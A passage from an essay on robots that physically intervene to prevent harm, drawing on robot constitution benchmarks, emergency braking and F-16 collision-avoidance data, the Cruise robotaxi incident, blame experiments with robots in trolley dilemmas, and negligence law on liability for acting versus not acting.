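| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal test, the best generated constitution beat having none by only about four points, and even that comparison is slightly unfair because the model without a constitution got a vaguer question. Most of its lead comes from the adversary test, which is the language-model equivalent of Vanderelst and Winfield's minus sign. Detailed rules are harder to invert than a general instruction to be good, but they protect people only if the attacker leaves the constitution in place.

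The winning constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and the model has to process it with every question. That takes too long for a robot with two seconds to reach a child. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%, which seems a much better tradeoff between score and length.

None of these scores measures whether a robot would rescue anyone. Some of the test's instructions are omissions, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on or a wet floor without a sign, but the person or robot is already responsible for most of these hazards. Other questions are written from the viewpoint of someone near the victim, such as a parent, but they still require a judgment about whether a given instruction is bad, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to notice the danger without any instruction. ASIMOV-2.0, the team's later test, came closer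 to measuring rescue because it required identifying the last moment to intervene.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports a higher figure. A model's judgments matched people's preferences 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. The questions and the constitution were both based on science fiction, so the close match is unsurprising. The fictional robots' own decisions matched people's preferences only 21.2% of the time, presumably because robots that behave badly make more interesting stories.

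Sermanet and colleagues imagine putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before the robot carries it out. This would be a good way to enforce a ban on injury, but it could not enforce the inaction clause, because the checker can only block actions. To enforce that clause, the robot would need something like the Ethical Layer, which can generate a rescue and order the robot to perform it.

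### What the rules of 2026 cover

Recent rules for humanoids mostly cover what the robot itself does to people. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles, says in its safety section that a robot's actions should minimise physical and psychological harm while preserving people's dignity and control. Makers' own advice is even more cautious. Unitree tells onlookers to keep their distance, and Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robot models for safety-critical work.

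China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robot research on 30 November. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers must make it possible for people to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operations when necessary. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention a duty to help people in danger. A power to stop the robot reverses Asimov's order of priority by putting human control above preventing harm. That is good for the man on the stepladder, but it would be a problem if a man with a knife could switch off the robot shielding his victim, so designers will have to decide who can stop the robot.

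Two days later, the industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethics of humanoid design. 周 and 张's Xinhua report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), lists the standard's main requirements, including a permanent identification code for each robot, limits on emotional companionship, and the user's active confirmation before any intimate physical contact. Unitree and its competitors AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the standard, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026).

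The confirmation rule appears among limits on emotional attachment, so its drafters were probably thinking of companion robots. But lifting a naked man out of a bath is intimate physical contact by most definitions, and if he is unconscious he cannot confirm anything. The final standard should make an exception for emergencies.

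## How well do machines that already take over in an emergency work?

Some machines already take over in an emergency without waiting for human confirmation. A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) can stop for a queue of traffic that its driver has not noticed, and an F-16 fighter jet can pull itself out of a dive if its pilot has passed out. These systems physically intervene within seconds against a danger they did not create. They are better evidence than a laboratory trial because people have relied on them for years and accident records show how often they helped.

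### From a warning to full braking

In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule requiring AEB on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* describes how such a system works:

1. Sensors, usually a camera, a radar or both, track the vehicle or person ahead and how quickly the gap is closing.
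2. If a crash may be imminent, the car warns the driver with a sound and a light, and sometimes a vibration.
3. If the driver does nothing, the car applies the brakes.
4. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds force.

Many cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) brake lightly at first, which slows the car somewhat and alerts the driver, and brake fully only when there is almost no other way to avoid the crash. They go through the scale of responses in about two seconds. Drivers can usually cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator hard, but the American rule bars carmakers from fitting a switch just for turning AEB off, though another setting, such as a towing mode, may disable it as a side effect.

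How early a car has to brake depends on its speed. If it is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and can slow down at a rate *a*, the last moment to brake comes when the time left before impact is

$$t=\frac{v}{2a}$$

| Speed | Dry road (*a* = 8 m/s²) | Snow (*a* = 2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 3.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 6.9 s |

A driver can often avoid a collision by swerving later than they would have to brake. Moving two metres sideways takes about 0.8 seconds in a hard swerve on a dry road, whatever the car's speed. At 50 km/h, the last moments to brake and to swerve are nearly the same, so a car that waits until then to brake will seldom interrupt a driver who has the situation under control. At 100 km/h, the car has to brake almost a second before an alert driver who plans to change lanes needs to act, so it will brake for some drivers who didn't need it to.

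### How many crashes does it prevent?

The best recent estimate comes from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, and the non-profit MITRE analyzes it. The study matched equipment records for 98 million cars against police crash reports from 16 states between 2016 and 2023.

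Cars with AEB are newer and may be driven differently from cars without it, and nobody knows how far each car travels. PARTS got around this by comparing how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle ran into them from behind. AEB should reduce the number of times a car hits the one in front, while being hit from behind mostly reflects how much time it spends in traffic. The basic estimate is

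$$\text{effectiveness}=1-\frac{S_1/C_1}{S_0/C_0}$$

where *S* counts the crashes in which a car struck the one ahead and *C* the crashes in which it was struck from behind. The subscript is 1 for cars with AEB and 0 for cars without. PARTS then adjusted for such things as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

| Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Striking the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
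| Striking the vehicle ahead, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Striking the vehicle ahead, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Striking a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Striking a pedestrian or cyclist, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works well for a machine that overrides people, cutting a common kind of crash by about half. The reduction grew from 45.5% in cars of model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in those of 2021–2023. The data show whether a car left the factory with AEB but not whether it was switched on, so the reduction may be somewhat larger when the system is working.

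The method may be biased in the other direction, because it assumes that AEB does not affect how often a car is struck from behind. A car that brakes suddenly may well be struck more often. If AEB raised the number of such crashes by 5% (an invented figure), the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 47% instead of 49%. This would hardly change the overall conclusion, but the study cannot detect the main harm one would expect from false braking, because it uses crashes of that kind as its baseline.

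The figure from insurance data is smaller, as expected, because AEB can't prevent most kinds of damage. The Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with AEB, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

The results for pedestrians are much weaker, and they matter more for a robot meant to protect people on foot. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, was more encouraging. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reported that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The two studies covered different cars and crashes, which may explain some of the gap. But IIHS found no difference at night on roads without streetlights, and NHTSA notes that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

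Newer automatic emergency braking systems still have trouble detecting pedestrians at night. The motoring association AAA tested some in 2025, and they failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). High-visibility clothing sometimes made detection less likely.

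PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for other conditions in which automatic emergency braking (AEB) may fall short. Among cars that struck the one ahead, those with AEB were more likely than those without it to have crashed on a curve, on a wintry road or with an older driver at the wheel. Among cars that struck pedestrians or cyclists, those with pedestrian AEB were more likely than those without it to have hit someone aged 15 to 19. These associations don't measure how effective AEB is, but the winter finding is what physics would predict. A car on snow may have to start braking four times as early as on a dry road, so its sensors have to recognise the danger from much farther away.

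Carmakers improve quickly on the situations that someone tests. When IIHS introduced a harder, higher-speed test in 2024, only three of the first ten small SUVs passed. Within a year, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, according to *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2025). But when AAA tested four 2026 models, it found gaps in how well automatic emergency braking prevents crashes at intersections, as Automotive Fleet reported in November. Similarly, a robot maker should not assume that a robot that scores well at catching people who fall forward can also catch people who fall sideways.

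### Braking for nothing

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that the cars had braked with nothing in the way. Six of the complaints described collisions with minor injuries. By the time the agency widened the investigation to about 3 million cars in 2024, it had dozens of reports of crashes and injuries. It also began investigating Teslas in February 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking while driver assistance was on. None of those complaints reported a crash or injury. Tesla had already recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 because a software update could trigger the emergency brakes by mistake.

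The original Honda figures amount to one complaint for every 6,000 cars. That surely understates the problem, because most people whose car brakes needlessly don't file a complaint. Even so, the benefits seem clearly to outweigh the harms. NHTSA expects its rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce about 24,000 injuries a year. Needless braking usually causes only a jolt against the seat belt, though it becomes dangerous when the driver behind is too close or not paying attention.

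The American standard, FMVSS 127, tests for both kinds of error. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a crash with a pedestrian is imminent.

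The standard also has two tests for unnecessary braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches during roadworks. The plate is harmless but reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. Both tests are run at 80 km/h, and the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking, roughly a quarter of the force of an emergency stop on a dry road.

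These tests are sensible, but they can't show how often a car brakes falsely in everyday driving. To be 95% confident that it does so less than once in 100,000 km, a tester would have to drive about 300,000 km without a false activation. NHTSA considered replacing the tests with a requirement that cars store data about their activations. That requirement would have been a good addition to the tests, because the data would have come from owners' everyday driving.

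An industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date still applies until the agency makes that change final. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency has also asked for data on false braking and the risks of braking unexpectedly.

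*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Nearly all new cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), and the delay would postpone the requirement that it work at high speed and in the dark. On 2 December IIHS announced that carmakers had reached the last milestone of a voluntary pledge to fit AEB, this time on heavier vehicles. Carmakers also face complaints about cars that brake for no reason and lawsuits over cars sold without AEB.

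### A jet that waits until the last moment

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes more control from a person than automatic emergency braking does, because it flies the aircraft. The US Air Force began using it in 2014. Before then, about three quarters of F-16 pil

ot deaths occurred when pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, often because they had lost consciousness in a tight turn or no longer knew which way was up.

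The system described in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart, Barfield, Griffin and colleagues, 2011) compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g. It performs this manoeuvre only when the predicted path is about to touch a safety margin above the terrain, and then returns control to the pilot.

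The recovery starts very late. In a dive at angle γ and speed *v*, a pull-up at *n* times the force of gravity loses a height of roughly

$$h=\frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)\,g}$$

An aircraft in a 50° dive at 250 m/s loses about 570 metres during a 5 g pull-up. It is descending at about 190 m/s, so the pull-up has to begin about three seconds before the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground, or slightly earlier if it has to roll upright first.

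The engineers ranked their requirements, and saving the pilot came last:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

This ranking makes sense even for a life-saving device, because most pilots will never be rescued by it in their careers. A system that occasionally caused a crash could therefore easily kill more people than it saved. If its data are unreliable, it has to leave the aircraft alone. The ranking is close to the one in *The Robots of Dawn*, which generally treats harm through action as worse than harm through inaction.

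The system waits until the last possible moment because it must not impede the pilot. F-16 pilots dive at the ground on purpose and fly low through valleys, and if the system pulled up early it would ruin these manoeuvres, so pilots would switch it off. Waiting also gives the system better evidence that the pilot needs help. A conscious pilot who knows where the ground is will almost always have pulled up by then, so a pilot who hasn't is probably unconscious or disoriented. The system therefore doesn't need to diagnose a blackout before it acts.

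A pilot who is awake can still overrule the recovery or pause the system, which matters in combat, where hitting the ground may not be the only danger. An unconscious pilot could interfere only by slumping onto the controls.

The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are convincing even without a control group. In 2016, a student in Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and went into a steep dive at full power. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while the student was still regaining consciousness. Without it, he would almost certainly have died.

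### A robotaxi that pulled over

The worst failure of this kind happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A car hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran into her and stopped. It then pulled over toward the side of the road, a manoeuvre that was meant to be safe, and dragged her about six metres at up to 11 km/h while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

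Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published both in January 2024. Exponent found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor side impact but to stay where it was after a frontal one. The software had also lost track of the woman, even though one camera still showed part of her legs. The taxi finally stopped because it registered a fault in the turning of its wheels, not because it had detected a person.

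Pulling over is usually a safe response for a car, since stopping in a traffic lane may cause another crash. It was a terrible response here because the car had no reliable information about where the woman was. Blocking a lane for a few minutes does so much less harm than dragging someone that the taxi should have stayed still even with only a one-in-a-thousand chance that she was underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would have checked before driving on.

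Another driver started the harm, and the taxi's braking probably reduced it, but neither fact excuses the second movement, when the taxi pulled over. The taxi first responded to an emergency on the road, but by the time it pulled over, it had become the main danger to her. A robot could make the same mistake if it shoved a man out of the way of a car, fell on him and then followed its normal routine for getting up.

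California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging at first, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

After touching someone, a machine should stay still until it has located that person, or until a human who can see the scene tells it to move. The exception would be a greater danger that is already visible, such as a lorry bearing down on them both. A ban on all movement after an impact would be too strict, because passengers sometimes need the vehicle to drive away, as they did when a Waymo taxi stayed still while a man punched its windows.

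### What a robot among people could copy

These machines work as well as they do partly because their task is so narrow:

| | Emergency braking | F-16 system | Robot among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A crash ahead | Hitting the ground | Falls, cars, water, fire, knives |
| Action | Brake | Roll upright and pull up | Block, push, catch, hold or let go |
| Whom it moves | The car's own occupants | The aircraft's own pilot | Anyone within reach |
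| Usual cost of a mistake | A jolt | A spoiled manoeuvre | A fright, a bruise or a fall |

A car needs little information about the obstacle ahead, because braking is nearly always the right response. A robot that sees a woman lurch in her kitchen has to determine whether she is fainting, dancing or dodging a wasp, because each calls for a different response. The effect of the robot's intervention is also much harder to predict than the F-16's. Engineers know how the jet responds to the controls, but nobody knows exactly how a startled person will twist when a robot grabs her arm.

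The people these machines move are seated and strapped in, which makes sudden force much safer. Most have also chosen to get into the vehicle. Pedestrian AEB protects strangers, but only by slowing the car that would otherwise hit them. Although the safety system did not create the danger, the car it controls is part of that danger, so the braking is closer to the ban on injury than to the inaction clause. AEB's success is therefore weak evidence that a robot should push pedestrians out of danger.

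Waiting before taking over, as the F-16 does, also suits a robot helping capable adults. If a man stumbles on the stairs, the robot can move its arms into place and close them only once he has failed to grab the banister. The robot must already be beside him, because a fall leaves far less time than an aircraft's dive. Waiting doesn't work for a toddler, whose failure to react is no sign that anything unusual is happening, and it would be a mistake with someone who has dementia and is walking toward a busy road.

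FMVSS 127's tests that a car doesn't brake unnecessarily are easier to copy, and every robot that may grab people should have to pass similar tests. The robot should leave people alone when they hug, wrestle with their children, drop to the floor to look under the sofa or do yoga near the top of the stairs. Makers should also record every intervention outside testing, including the mistaken ones, and give the records to a regulator. Without these records, nobody would know how often robots had grabbed people unnecessarily, and complaints would be as poor a guide as they are for cars.

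The closest thing to automatic emergency braking for people on foot would be a device that protects only its own user from only one danger, such as a walking frame that closes around someone who starts to fall. MIT's E-BAR is such a device, though its user has to press a button. In a false alarm, the frame would squeeze its user unnecessarily, which is more annoying than a tug on the seat belt but much less dangerous than being tackled by a humanoid robot.

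## What do people expect of a robot that sees someone in danger?

The usefulness of robots that physically intervene to prevent harm depends partly on what people want from them. If a walking frame squeezes its owner for no reason every week, the owner will soon stop using it, however many falls it could have prevented. Psychologists have mostly studied what people want with versions of the trolley problem, in which saving some people means killing someone else. Very few rescues require that, but the experiments do compare robots that act with robots that do nothing, and a few other studies come closer to an ordinary rescue.

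### A robot at the switch

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, were the first to compare how people judge humans and robots in the same dilemma. In two online experiments, 316 people read about an emergency in a coal mine and judged the choice it involved. A train with no brakes is about to hit a wall and kill the miners on board. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner.

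In the first experiment, 73.5% thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train and 65.4% thought it permissible for the human, according to a reanalysis in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021). With only 127 people, that difference could easily be chance. The difference was much larger in the second experiment. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* reports that 49% thought it wrong for the human to switch the train, but only 13% thought it wrong for the robot. When the train was not switched, 15% thought the human was wrong to do nothing and 30% thought the robot was.

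Komatsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 503 people in Japan. They then tried a more gruesome version on 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans, in which the only way to stop the train is to open a chute, and a miner falls through it to his death. These are the average amounts of blame, out of 100:

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
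| Malle and colleagues, second experiment | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, both countries | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In all three experiments, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. But in every row, they also blamed the robot more for killing one miner than for letting the others die, so the first result doesn't show that people demand that robots act. A manufacturer that only wanted to avoid blame would have its robot leave the switch alone.

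In the chute experiment, participants blamed the robot 9.4 points more than the human for doing nothing, an effect size of 0.36 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who judged the robot would assign more blame than one who judged the human about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Opinions about what the robot was allowed to do varied more by country. Among the Japanese students, 50.6% would permit a robot to open the chute and 39.7% would permit a human to. The Americans made almost no distinction, with 54.8% permitting a robot to and 56.8% permitting a human to.

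Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the difference in blame may arise mainly because people sympathize with the human. They can imagine why a man would hesitate to kill a stranger, so they blame him less, but they may not extend the same sympathy to a robot.

### Does the difference hold up?

Taken alone, the American half of the chute experiment found no significant difference in blame for doing nothing. This null result is weak evidence against the effect, because the sample was too small. The effect size was 0.24, which takes about 270 people per group to detect reliably, and the American sample had only about 105 per group. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, in which the contrast between acting and doing nothing differed between humans and robots by an average of 0.25 standard deviations.

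Two other studies found that people judged humans and robots alike. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that in an earlier Japanese study by Komatsu, neither the type of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the choice was. Scheutz and Malle then gave 199 Americans a version of the mine story in which hitting the lone miner slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the others. The difference between human and robot disappeared. For both, about 36% thought it wrong to act and 16% thought it wrong not to. Scheutz and Malle suspect that the 2015 wording was ambiguous and that some participants had pictured the human, but not the robot, using the miner to slow the train.

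The averages in the table also leave out some participants. In the chute experiment, Komatsu and colleagues excluded 151 of the 703 people who judged a robot, because those 151 had written that a robot is not a proper target of moral judgment or that its designers deserved the blame. If all of them would have given the robot zero blame, its average for doing nothing would fall from 23.7 to about 18.6, and the gap between the robot and the human would shrink from 9.4 points to 4.3. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people blame robots, but a company that wants to know how the public will react needs to include them.

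People can also think a robot did something wrong without holding it fully responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), participants in the United States, Japan and Germany found a pilot's action about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a robot. But they held the human more responsible, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States and 1.22 in Germany. In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham found no such difference in blame. They ran three studies with 628 people, covering driving, medicine and military decisions, and participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine.

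Whether people blame a robot more for acting or for failing to act also depends on how it looks. Malle and Scheutz ran three more studies of the mine dilemma in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* reports that when participants saw a picture of a mechanical robot, they blamed it more for leaving the switch alone than for using it. They blamed a humanoid robot more for using the switch, as they did a human.

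Overall, people seem to judge robots much as they judge humans, though they may be a little less forgiving when a robot does nothing.

### Bruises instead of deaths

Unlike the robot in the mine, a robot that shoves a child out of the road harms the same person it saves, and the harm is normally a bruise. Most people would presumably permit the shove, which might increase the blame for doing nothing. In the chute experiment, participants who thought acting was permissible blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human for failing to act. Among all participants, the difference was 9.4 points.

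But if people excuse the human in the mine because his decision is hard, they have no reason to excuse someone who watches a child walk into traffic. They would then blame the human more too, and the difference in blame between human and robot could disappear. The mine experiments can't show which of these would happen.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a paper on how a robot's appearance affects judgments of its decisions, describes two lines of research that come closer to this question. One concerns nurses whose patients refuse medication. People accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a robot nurse, even when the circumstances and consequences are identical. They allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that would violate the patient's autonomy.

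This result is consistent with the views of Draper and Sorell's focus groups, who wanted Louis's robot only to phone for help after a fall. Forcing medication on a patient is more intrusive than taking someone's elbow, and a patient who refuses it has had time to think. So the result suggests that people probably don't want a robot to hold the man on the stepladder, but it is weaker evidence about a toddler at the kerb.

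The other line of research concerns a rescue at sea in which the rescuer can save either two drunk people who caused an accident or one innocent victim. People accept either choice from a human lifeguard, but they think badly of a robot that saves the two drunk people. This suggests that people don't simply want robots to save as many lives as possible. Their preference would also be a bad rule to program, because the robot would have to work out who was drunk and who was at fault before rescuing anyone.

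Intervening when nobody is in danger may be especially bad for a robot's reputation. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines mostly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If a neighbour grabs a woman's arm because he wrongly thinks she is about to fall, he can apologise and she will probably forgive him, but a robot that makes the same mistake may get no credit for its good reasons.

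Judging a robot by outcomes is also a problem when its rescue succeeds, because people can't see the accident it prevented. If a robot pushes a boy out of the way of a car and the car then stops, onlookers see only a boy with a grazed knee and a car that never touched him. The robot looks as bad as if the push had been a mistake, which is a good practical reason for it to keep a recording of the seconds before it acted.

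### Approving of a robot and living with one

People may approve of a machine they would not buy. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found in 2016 that Americans approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted other people to buy them, but would themselves rather have cars that protected the passengers.

The owner of a household robot that stops to help strangers gives up much less, usually only some time and perhaps some groceries, so I expect a smaller gap between approving of such a robot and buying one. But its mistakes mainly affect the people who live with it. Someone could reasonably want a rescue robot at a school crossing, where many of its alarms would be real, but not in their kitchen.

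Nearly everyone will say that a robot should catch a falling child, so a survey limited to that question will reveal little. Describing the robot's errors as well would be more informative. Participants could choose which they would have at home, and say what they would pay for it: a robot that only shouts, a robot that catches one person and needlessly grabs a hundred others, or no robot. Better still, they could live with a robot for a month, since people are poor judges of how annoying something will become over time.

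People are also somewhat reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. The nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025), 16 participants (19%) raised worries about robots and morality. One thought that "individuals" who cannot be held accountable should not make moral decisions at all.

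This reluctance probably matters less in an emergency. A patient who prefers a human doctor to a machine can usually see one, but a robot may be the only help available to someone who is drowning. It would be strange to infer from people's dislike of robot judges that they would refuse a robot's help in that situation.

People may not need to trust a robot's moral judgment to accept its warnings. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of moral advice in military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". A robot that points out a crack in a ladder is supplying intel, which the owner can check by looking.

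### Should designers follow these judgments?

Komatsu and colleagues argue that trust in robots will depend on how people judge the robots' moral decisions, so designers need to know which norms people endorse. Expectations matter more directly in rescues, because wrong ones can get people hurt. A father who believes the robot will catch his daughter may not run to her himself, and a woman who doesn't expect a robot to touch her may fight it when it tries to help her on the stairs.

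Makers can unintentionally lead people to expect help that a robot will not give. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes a hypothetical rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help, then passes by because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. The victim would understandably be furious. A milk robot that can only telephone should therefore say that it has called an ambulance, not that it is there to help. A robot's appearance may also raise expectations. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour is among the factors that lead people to see a machine as a moral agent.

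Popular opinion is too unstable to decide whom a robot should save. When Scheutz and Malle asked about the human first, 14% of people thought it wrong for him to do nothing, but 35% thought so when the question about the robot came first, although the mine scenario was the same. Even a stable majority can be wrong, as it would be if it wanted robots to check swimmers for alcohol before rescuing them.

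It seems reasonable to give public opinion more weight on matters of preference, such as how loudly a robot should warn people or whether it may touch an adult's arm to get their attention. A dislike of being touched is not a mistake that engineers should correct. But whether a robot pulls a toddler out of the road should not depend on a survey, and a difference of four percentage points between Japanese and American students given the chute problem does not justify giving children in the two countries different chances of being rescued.

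## Who is liable when a robot intervenes badly, and when it does nothing?

Companies must comply when a court orders them to pay damages, whereas they can ignore a survey about what their robots should do. In most English-speaking countries, courts are much more likely to order damages when a robot hurts someone than when it fails to help. Lawyers call acting badly misfeasance and failing to act nonfeasance. The distinction partly protects people's freedom to mind their own business, which a robot doesn't need. But because a robot can't be sued, the defendant will be its maker, owner or operator, who can all rely on the ordinary rules, including this distinction.

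### Making matters worse

The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) shows how far these rules go. In March 2014 Martin Kendall skidded on black ice, waved at passing traffic to warn it, and phoned the police. Officers arrived, swept up the debris and put out a "police slow" sign. They then removed the sign and left while the ice was still on the road. Less than half an hour later, another car skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both drivers.

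The court called this a serious dereliction of the officers' duty to the public, but it rejected the claim by Tindall's widow. In negligence, the law of careless harm, people generally have a duty not to make others worse off but no duty to protect them from a danger that somebody or something else created. To decide whether someone is worse off, courts ask what would have happened if the defendant had never got involved.

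The judgment illustrates this with three fires. One fire brigade turned off a building's sprinklers, the fire spread, and the brigade had to pay. Another brigade left without checking the neighbouring premises, and a third couldn't find enough water. Neither of these two had to pay, because they left the owners no worse off than if they had never come. For the same reason, a rescuer who carelessly fails to save a drowning man is not liable for his death.

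Under this rule, the maker would therefore owe no damages if its robot waded into a pond, failed to lift a child and waded out again, unless the robot kept somebody else from helping. The maker might owe damages if the robot carried the child into deeper water and dropped her.

Pushing someone is harder to judge. Suppose a robot shoves a man out of the way of a reversing lorry and he breaks his wrist. He is better off if the lorry would have hit him, but not if the driver was about to brake. In the sprinkler case, the fire brigade had to prove that the building would have burned down anyway. A robot maker in the same position would have to prove that the lorry would have hit the man.

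Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that courts can already infer who was at fault from the detailed data modern machines keep, so liability law needs no overhaul. That seems right for an ordinary collision. When a robot pushes someone out of a lorry's path, however, the push changes what happens next, so a recording can show how fast the lorry was moving but not whether the driver would have stopped.

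Bystanders have a simpler claim. In another case the judgment discusses, police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer in a shopping street fell on a frail 76-year-old woman. The police were liable because it was foreseeable that the struggle would injure somebody nearby. A company whose robot tackles an attacker with a knife on a crowded pavement could be liable to injured bystanders on the same grounds.

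### Promises, passengers and people who stop helping

The rule against liability for doing nothing has exceptions. Allen Linden, in *Toward Tort Liability for Bad Samaritans* (2016), sets out the American ones from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law. A duty to act can arise if:

- the defendant's earlier conduct created the danger;
- the defendant has a special relationship with the person in danger, as a school has with its pupils, or with the person causing it;
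- the defendant has undertaken to protect someone, and people rely on this or it increases the risk;
- the defendant has taken charge of someone who is helpless;
- a statute requires the defendant to protect others, and a court decides to base a duty on it.

The special relationships also include those of a carrier with its passengers and an innkeeper with guests. A robotaxi company is presumably a carrier. When a Waymo car stood still in San Francisco while a man punched its windows, the company, unlike a passing driver who saw the attack, may therefore have had a duty to take reasonable care to get its passengers away.

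An undertaking, or taking on the task of protecting someone, matters most for robots because they can so easily give one by accident. In *Kent v Griffiths*, which *Tindall* also discusses, a doctor called an ambulance for a woman having an asthma attack. The ambulance service repeatedly said it would arrive within minutes but took 40, and she suffered brain damage. The court held the service liable and accepted that, without the false assurances, somebody would have driven her to hospital in time.

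A robot that tells a man on the floor "Help is on its way" gives the same kind of assurance. If its call didn't go through, he may lie there waiting instead of shouting to a neighbour. A robot should confirm that somebody has answered before it says this.

*Tindall* also settled that a defendant can be liable for discouraging another rescuer. Kendall would have kept warning drivers if the police hadn't come. The claim failed only because the officers, who saw him as just an injured motorist, had no reason to know this. A comment from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) argues that this principle would have changed the outcome of an earlier case in which a woman phoned the police for protection and her former partner killed her before they came.

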